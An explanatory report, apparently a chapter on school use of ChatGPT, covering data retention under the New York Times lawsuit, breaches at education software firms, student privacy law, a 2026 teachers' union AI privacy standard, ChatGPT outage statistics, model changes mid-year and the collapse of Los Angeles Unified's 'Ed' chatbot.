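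In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve conversations, which lapsed on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still keeps some conversations from April to September 2025 in separate storage that only a small legal and security team can open, so it may still have a copy of a chat that a student in Ohio deleted that June. It no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

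The same lawsuit led to the largest known disclosure of ChatGPT conversations. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, and OpenAI complied after losing its appeal. Before handing over the chats, it ran them through a process meant to remove or mask personal information, and it restricted what the newspaper's side could copy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded Edu, Enterprise and Business customers.

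No school was a party to the case, but a random sample of ordinary users' chats must include schoolwork. If one chat in a hundred involved a student or teacher at work, the sample would contain 200,000 such chats. Masking names gives some protection, as does limiting access to lawyers and experts under court supervision. OpenAI, as the defendant, has an interest in presenting the demand as an invasion of privacy, but a court order overrides a company's promise to delete data. The Edu exemption came from these orders, and another court could decide differently.

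### Break-ins at ordinary school software companies

Schools already keep far more student data in other companies' systems than in ChatGPT, and criminals have repeatedly stolen it:

| When | Company and its role | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Illuminate Education, school software | Millions of students, some with disability and medical information |
| December 2024 | PowerSchool, student records | 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers |
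| March 2026 | Infinite Campus, student records | No total; 11 million students are on the system |
| April 2026 | McGraw-Hill, textbooks and digital lessons | 13.5 million email addresses |
| April 2026 | Instructure, owner of the Canvas learning platform | 275 million users, according to a Wisconsin listing |
| October 2026 | ETS, which helps run California's state tests | Millions of current and former students |

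The figures for PowerSchool, Infinite Campus and McGraw-Hill come from the security company SOCRadar. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reports the ETS theft.

The Canvas break-in accounted for about 80% of the people affected by American data breaches that state agencies and the federal health department listed in the first half of 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). The figure of 275 million needs some caution because it is not far short of the population of the United States, so it must include people abroad, people who left school long ago or duplicate accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported at the time that the hackers threatened to leak data on "tens of millions" of students and staff. Even that lower figure is thousands of times the number of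 shared chats that Fast Company found.

The hackers got in on 30 April by exploiting a weakness in Instructure's own systems, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Instructure said they took names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between users. A student might tell ChatGPT about a family crisis much as they would in a private message to a teacher.

The penalty for weak data protection can be small. In November 2025, Illuminate Education agreed to pay $5.1 million to settle claims by California, Connecticut and New York over the 2021 breach, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws*. The settlement amounts to $1.70 per student if the breach exposed three million students.

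A district that blocks ChatGPT for data security but keeps its other software therefore removes only a small part of its risk. But these records don't prove that OpenAI protects data better than PowerSchool did. A student records system is designed to hold every child's details, while ChatGPT holds only what people type. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, so a thief who reached the stored conversations could do enormous damage, and much of the stolen material would be more intimate than a name and an ID number.

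### What OpenAI promises for each kind of account

The main differences between the two kinds of account under OpenAI's terms are these. The retention rules are those that OpenAI published in 2025.

| | Personal account (Free, Plus, Pro) | School-managed account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Retention | User decides; deleted chats go within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | In ChatGPT Edu, administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days, with legal exceptions |
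| Administrator access | None, unless the school takes over an account opened with a school email address | Administrators control membership and roles |
| Age | 13 or over, with a parent's permission under 18 | ChatGPT for Teachers admits verified staff only |
| Who answers for a breach | OpenAI does not warrant that content will be secure (outside Europe), and the school has no contract to enforce | OpenAI answers to the district under their contract; the district answers to families |

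The row on training describes a default setting, which someone might change. A contract can make it a fixed rule. The usual contract for ChatGPT for Teachers is the National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard text from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, which helps schools with such agreements. OpenAI's 16-state agreement uses this text.

The 16 states include New York and Texas, and a separate agreement covers California. Several districts that joined OpenAI's programme in August 2026, such as Baltimore, Boise and Colorado's St. Vrain Valley, are in other states and presumably needed their own arrangements.

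### How the privacy laws apply

FERPA applies to schools that receive federal money, not to OpenAI. If a company counts as a "school official", a school may share student records with it without asking each parent. The company must do a job that school staff would otherwise do, use the records only for that job, and let the school control how it uses them. In Anthropic's terms for American schools, for example, the company agrees to act as a school official, the student data stays under the school's control, and the school confirms that it has the legal authority to appoint the company.

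A teacher's personal ChatGPT account falls under consumer terms, which give the school no control over student data. If she pastes in a student's grades with the name attached, the school has probably violated FERPA even if nothing leaks. A student who enters their own grades in their own account doesn't violate FERPA, because the law only limits what schools disclose. It therefore offers little protection to students who share personal information with ChatGPT at home.

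COPPA protects only children under 13. OpenAI's terms bar them from personal accounts, so a teacher who has 11-year-olds sign up is asking them to break the terms. COPPA rarely applies to ChatGPT for Teachers, which has no student users, because a teacher's description of a child isn't information collected from the child. The law matters most for classroom AI tools that younger children use themselves. The updated federal rule, effective from 22 April 2026, tightened the requirements on consent and breach notices, according to the security company Dataminr.

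New York's Education Law 2-d is the simplest to apply. It requires a signed vendor agreement, which a personal ChatGPT account doesn't have, so a New York teacher can't lawfully enter identifiable student records into one, whatever settings she uses. Districts in New York can meet the requirement through OpenAI's 16-state agreement, and Clarkstown and Pocantico Hills are among those that have joined its programme. New York City also does its own review of each product.

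### Privacy ratings and security audits

Few districts have the staff to examine a company's security themselves, so many rely on outside ratings. Denver, for example, uses those of Common Sense Privacy. The ratings help districts compare products, but they can't predict a break-in. Each rating also covers a particular product, so a poor rating for the ordinary version of ChatGPT doesn't necessarily apply to a school-managed account with different terms.

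For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 are international standards for managing security and privacy. An audit examines only a sample of what a company does, so a clean report means an incident is less likely but still possible. Audits also don't stop a teacher from pasting student records into the wrong account.

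*ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) reports that researchers found ChatGPT too slow to alert parents to unsafe conversations. Faster alerts would make the service safer but would also pass on more of what teenagers type, so schools shouldn't read a child safety result as a privacy rating.

### The union agreements of 2026

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has tried to get stronger promises from AI companies than the law requires. Microsoft signed an agreement in September 2026 with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body linked to the union, and Anthropic signed in November. Sparks reported in September that the union was still negotiating with OpenAI. The union has announced only Microsoft and Anthropic as signatories, so the agreement does not appear to cover ChatGPT so far.

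The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets these main rules for a company that signs:

- It may not train AI models on anything students or staff enter, even with the names removed. The one exception is for safety and security, such as detecting threats or abuse.
- It must report a suspected breach to the school within 72 hours of learning of it.
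- It must delete data from its active systems within 180 days of a school's request.
- It answers for breaches that its suppliers cause.
- It must hold or be working towards outside security certifications, and have an independent team try to break into its systems every year.
- It may not give students chatbots that simulate friendship.

Some of these rules would have changed past incidents. Mixpanel took 16 days to hand over the affected data, while the 72-hour limit starts as soon as a company reasonably suspects a breach. Other rules add little, such as the deadline for erasing deleted chats, which is six times as long as the 30 days OpenAI says it already takes at most. The standard also would not have stopped the order in the New York Times case, because it lets a company keep data under a legal hold.

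The rules cover only products that a company designs mainly for education and provides under an agreement with a school, so they exclude general-purpose software even when a school licenses it. If OpenAI signed, ChatGPT for Teachers would probably qualify, but a student's personal account would not. A company may use technical data about how people use its product to improve that product, as long as nobody can link the data to a person.

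It's less clear which schools already have these protections. Sparks reports that Microsoft's terms apply to existing contracts from 1 November, and *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cover its existing district agreements. The American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement* (2026) describes the standards as enforceable in thousands of schools. But the standard applies to customers who have "opted in", and the National Academy for AI Instruction kept that wording in the copy Anthropic signed. Fortune (2026) also describes the Microsoft terms as enforceable once a district's own agreement includes them. The companies may be going further than the standard requires, but a district would be wise to get the terms in writing.

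A district with those terms in its contract can end the contract over a serious breach that the company doesn't fix, and it can seek damages. The Academy must give the company reasonable time to fix the problem and consult its senior managers before it can withdraw recognition, but it can go straight to court to prevent serious harm. The agreement sets no fixed fines, lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and lets a company leave with 60 days' notice, but the ban on training with data already collected is permanent.

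The text also contradicts itself on how long the duty to report breaches lasts. Under one clause, it lasts as long as the company holds a school's data, but another clause can end it two years after the contract ends. Sparks describes the duty as permanent, which fits only the first clause. A school that leaves a supplier should make sure the supplier has deleted the school's data.

The standard's requirements on accuracy are weaker than those on data, and stronger ones would be hard to write for a technology that always makes some mistakes. A company may not knowingly build a system that produces false or misleading content, but an inaccurate answer alone is not a violation if the company has reasonable safeguards and acts on significant problems. Students must also get a notice, in age-appropriate language, that answers may be wrong.

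Some people question how independent the arrangement is. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are partners with the union in the five-year, $23 million project that created the Academy, so companies help fund the body that is supposed to hold them to the standard. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay praises the limits on data but objects that the deal does not address whether students should use such products at all. Michael Mulgrew, whose New York union helped announce the deals, still supports the city's moratorium despite the better data terms.

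### One teacher and thirty essays

Suppose a ninth-grade teacher wants ChatGPT's comments on 30 essays about a difficult moment in the students' lives. Each essay has the student's name at the top. Her risk depends on which account she uses and whether she removes the names:

| Account | Names left on | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal account | Probable FERPA breach; OpenAI may train on the essays unless she has opted out | Smaller legal risk, unless the content identifies someone; training is still possible |
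| A ChatGPT for Teachers workspace she opened alone | No training by default, but she may lack the authority to accept a privacy agreement for the district | Smaller legal risk; no training by default |
| A workspace her district runs | The district's contract covers the essays if it allows this use | Lowest risk of the six |

In the middle row, the district is responsible for the student records but may not know that the teacher's workspace exists. The teacher may reasonably believe the paperwork is done, because she has an education product and has ticked a box about student data. She should ask the district before uploading anything with a student's name on it.

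Some risks remain even when the district runs the account and has a good contract. Someone who steals a teacher's password can read the students' essays, a fault at OpenAI could expose them, and a court could order the company to keep them. Removing the students' names reduces the harm in all of these cases, so it is worth doing even in a district-run account.

Removing names protects students less than it seems to, because the essays are stored in an account with her name and school email address on it. Anyone who sees both has only her 30 students to consider when working out who wrote each essay. Sparks gives the example of an unnamed essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine. If another teacher asks the same tool for help with a letter to a child whose parents split up after that holiday, the two requests together could identify the student. Studies have found that AI models can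 often identify people from supposedly anonymous data, Sparks reports, though none has tested this on student records.

A whole class is harder to protect than one student. If one essay in a hundred contains a detail that identifies its author, the chance that at least one student in a class of 30 is identifiable is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If one in ten does, the chance is 96%. The rate for personal essays is probably closer to one in ten, while the rate for answers to the same question about photosynthesis would be well below one in a hundred.

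She can reduce the risk further by numbering the essays and keeping the list of names on paper. She also needs to check the file names, headers and the text itself, where a student may have written "my sister Leila, who is in tenth grade". For the two or three essays that describe abuse, illness or a family's immigration status, she would do better to write the comments herself.

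## Outages, changing models and vendors that fail

By most counts ChatGPT works more than 99% of the time, so a teacher who builds a few lessons a year around it will probably not lose one to a complete outage. Partial faults, such as file uploads that fail for most of a school day, are much more common. The product also changes during the school year. A small vendor can go out of business, as the company behind Los Angeles's chatbot did in 2024.

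### How much of the time ChatGPT is available

OpenAI's status page gives ChatGPT's uptime, the share of time it was working. Outside trackers measure outages differently. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* relies mainly on users' complaints, while Pingoru's *ChatGPT Outage History* copies OpenAI's incident notices and records how long each stayed open.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
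|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025–March 2026 | ChatGPT as a whole | 99.91% uptime |
| OpenAI | Undated, July 2026 or later | Conversations only | 99.95% uptime |
| OpenAI | Undated, July 2026 or later | All 16 parts of ChatGPT | 99.26% uptime |
| Outage.Report | 12 months to 3 September 2026 | 22 outages | 22 h 29 min down, or 99.74% uptime |
| Pingoru | April–late October 2026 | Hours with any incident open | 719 of 4,980 hours, or 14% |

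The 99.26% figure is lower than the uptime of any single part, so it probably counts any time when at least one of the 16 parts was faulty as downtime. A teacher who only needs the chat window can use the 99.95% figure.

Pingoru's 14% includes small faults and the time OpenAI keeps an incident open while engineers watch the recovery, so it isn't a measure of downtime. On 5 October 2026, for example, an incident stayed open for seven hours although OpenAI had dealt with the problem within the first hour.

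OpenAI warns that its figures combine all plans and models, so one customer's experience may differ from the average. On 26 January 2026, ChatGPT failed for about an hour for free and logged-out users only, according to IsDown's *ChatGPT availability degraded for free and logged out users* (2026). A teacher with a paid account could have noticed nothing wrong while her students got error messages. Several faults in September affected only the paid Plus and Pro plans.

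### What 99.5% means over a school year

A school year of 180 six-hour days has 1,080 hours. At 99.5% availability, ChatGPT would be down for 5.4 of them. At 99.95% it would be down for about half an hour, and at 99.26% for eight hours.

The effect of this average downtime depends on how it is spread. If the 5.4 hours came as 54 failures of six minutes each, most classes would wait and carry on, but a single failure of 5.4 hours would take up nearly a whole school day. The chance that it falls on one particular teacher's assessment day is 1 in 180. If 100 teachers each choose a day at random for an assessment that needs ChatGPT, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them chooses the day of the failure. That teacher then has to reschedule an assessment the students have already revised for.

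The calculation also assumes that faults are as likely at night as during lessons. Many of the recorded ones fell in the school day.

### Outages in school hours

The times below come from OpenAI's account of the June 2025 outage, its *Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations* (2026), Pingoru and IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Length | Where it fell in the day |
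|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 June 2025 | Up to about 35% of ChatGPT requests | 15 h 24 min | Worst from 5 to 11 am in New York, 10 am to 4 pm in London |
| Tuesday 3 February 2026 | Loading and starting chats | 2 h 23 min | After school in New York; 12:23 to 2:46 pm in Los Angeles |
| Tuesday 8 September 2026 | File uploads | 4 h 37 min | 10:39 am to 3:16 pm in New York |
| Thursday 10 September 2026 | Links to shared projects | 12 h 7 min | Until 10:28 am in New York and 3:28 pm in London |
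| Wednesday 25 November 2026 | Some chats | 4 h 24 min | 6:49 to 11:13 am in New York, 11:49 am to 4:13 pm in London |

The June 2025 outage began with a routine update to the servers that run OpenAI's models. The update restarted networking software, which cut many of the servers off from the network. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly, so its engineers had to reinstall the servers' software.

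At the worst point, about 10 students in a class of 30 would have got an error on their first try. If each retry also had a 35% chance of failing, about four would still have been stuck after the second try and one after the third. A class willing to retry could have managed, but a timed task would have been unfair.

Ordinary chat kept working during the faults of 8 and 10 September, but the faults would have stopped a lesson in which students upload lab results or open a project that the teacher has shared by link. The second fault continued into the first morning of New York City's school year.

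Schools with a ChatGPT contract can still have problems with the service. OpenAI's notice for 25 November, *ChatGPT is experiencing elevated conversation errors* (2026), lists the Education plan among those affected. The cause can also lie outside OpenAI, which blamed a supplier for an outage of about three hours on 18 November 2025, according to IsDown's *Access issues affecting OpenAI websites* (2025).

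IsDown counted 41 ChatGPT incidents in the 90 days to mid-November 2026. Only two were major, and half of the 41 ended within 1 hour 48 minutes. Incidents also come in clusters. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported four in four days in late July, when most American and British schools were on holiday.

### What researchers have measured

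Most research on failures in AI services uses server records. *BurstGPT* (2024) found that more than 5% of requests to a conversation service failed on average, far more than in ordinary cloud services. In that study, "ChatGPT" refers to a model, which the researchers compared with GPT-4. The failure figure is too old to describe the service now.

Later studies sort failures by cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) traced most incidents in Microsoft's services to infrastructure, meaning the machines and networks the models run on. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into infrastructure failures, wrongly configured models, faults in the software that runs the models, and operational failures.

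Engineers can use these findings to prevent outages, but for a teacher, a lesson fails just as badly if the school's wifi drops, a filter blocks the site or six students have forgotten their passwords, and none of those problems appear in OpenAI's logs. An outage at 11 am also doesn't disrupt any lessons if nobody planned to use ChatGPT that morning.

Little research measures how often this happens. CDT's survey comes closest, but its 23% figure combines tools that didn't work as described with other problems. In a better study, teachers would record every lesson they planned around ChatGPT, noting whether it started on time, whether every student could log in and whether the chatbot behaved as it had when they tested it.

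### When the product changes after the lesson is planned

OpenAI updated the models behind everyday chats three times between August and late November 2026. A fault notice from 15 September concerns GPT-5.6 on paid plans, while IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) concerns GPT-6 on paid plans. Students who accept the default get the new model, even if an older one stays on the menu for a while. On 23 September the model menu disappeared from phones for about 25 minutes, during the evening in New York.

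A better model can spoil an assignment that relies on the old model's mistakes. For example, a history teacher might ask ChatGPT in September for an account of a local strike, find three mistakes and write a worksheet that tells students to find them. By November a newer model may get two of the three right, and students will spend the lesson looking for errors that aren't there. Sivenas's lesson in Greece, built on questions that ChatGPT-5 was known to get wrong, would have the same problem.

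Changes in what the chatbot will do can be just as disruptive, as some teachers found in 2023 when it stopped grading student work. ChatGPT's teen version can offer steps instead of an answer, so if a task asks students to get a full solution from ChatGPT and criticise it, a 17-year-old might now get hints while an 18-year-old in the same class gets the solution. A new cap on messages would also divide a class, because the students who write the most prompts would reach it first.

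A district can withdraw ChatGPT mid-year because of new features, as Denver did in January 2026. Any teacher there who had planned a ChatGPT lesson for February had to rewrite it.

### Los Angeles and "Ed"

Los Angeles Unified commissioned a chatbot called Ed for its students and families and launched it on 20 March 2024. Ed was meant to use each student's grades, assignments and other records to, for example, tell a student she was falling behind in reading and link her directly to help. At launch it answered only questions it recognised and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher", according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024).

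The supplier was AllHere, a Boston startup whose other school customers mostly used an older text-messaging tool for reducing absences. Its contract with the district was worth up to $6 million over five years. In Young (2024), *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?*, the consultant Michael Feldstein guessed that combining so many of the district's data systems could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid.

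On 14 June 2024, AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay. The district switched the chatbot off the same day, 86 days after the launch. It had paid about $3 million. Students could still reach the same information through menus and links. A month later, the Los Angeles Times (2024) had trouble finding students or staff who had used any part of the system, so few lessons can have depended on Ed.

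AllHere filed for bankruptcy that August with $18,000 in savings (Keierleber, 2024, *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*). In November, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud. They allege she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who championed Ed, resigned in June 2026, four months after the FBI searched his home and office. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him.

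The contract made all student data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete a student's information on request. The district said the same protections would apply whatever happened to the company. But Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, alleged that the chatbot had shared students' personal information with other companies unnecessarily and had processed seven of every eight requests on servers overseas. A district official said this would break the contract, and the district's inspector general opened an inquiry.

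A right to deletion is also hard to use when a company has no staff left to delete the records. When the education company ConnectEDU went bankrupt in 2014, its privacy policy promised that users could delete their records before any sale. The Federal Trade Commission asked the court to protect them, but Education Week (2014) reported that the company no longer had employees to carry out the commission's proposals.

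OpenAI is much less likely to close overnight than AllHere was. But many classroom AI tools come from smaller companies, so a district that rejects ChatGPT over privacy and buys one of those tools instead may be accepting a higher risk that its supplier will fail.

### What schools can do about it

A paper alternative is the cheapest protection and works against every kind of failure. The teacher can save and print ChatGPT's answers the evening before, and students can criticise them much as they would live ones. Paper can't replace practice at writing prompts, so an assessment that needs the live chatbot should have a reserve date.

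A second chatbot is a less reliable backup than it appears on paper. If two services were each down 0.5% of the time, independently, both would be down together for less than two minutes in a school year. But Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Grok were all disrupted for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. No company has linked the three failures.

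Some alternatives also depend on OpenAI. In its log of that day, Duke University listed both ChatGPT Edu and its own DukeGPT as affected and warned about any application that relies on OpenAI's models (Duke IT, *AI*, 2026). A second tool is still useful in the ordinary case, when one company's service fails. Ticong advises businesses to rehearse the switch, and a class could do the same by spending ten minutes on the second tool before an important lesson. The second tool has to be on the district's approved list, with student accounts already set up.

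A contract can require notice before a supplier changes models or removes a feature, and a district could ask for such changes to wait until a holiday. Consumer terms offer nothing like that. Notice does little to help if the supplier runs out of money, so Los Angeles would have benefited most from terms requiring payment on delivery and regular deletion of old data while the company still had staff to do it.

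Careful buying would help too. In *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026), the researcher Rachel White warns districts not to rely on word-of-mouth recommendations. In Young's article, Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania suggests putting $10,000 into five teacher-based projects instead of making one multimillion-dollar bet. If a supplier to one of those projects failed, only a few teachers would have to change their plans.
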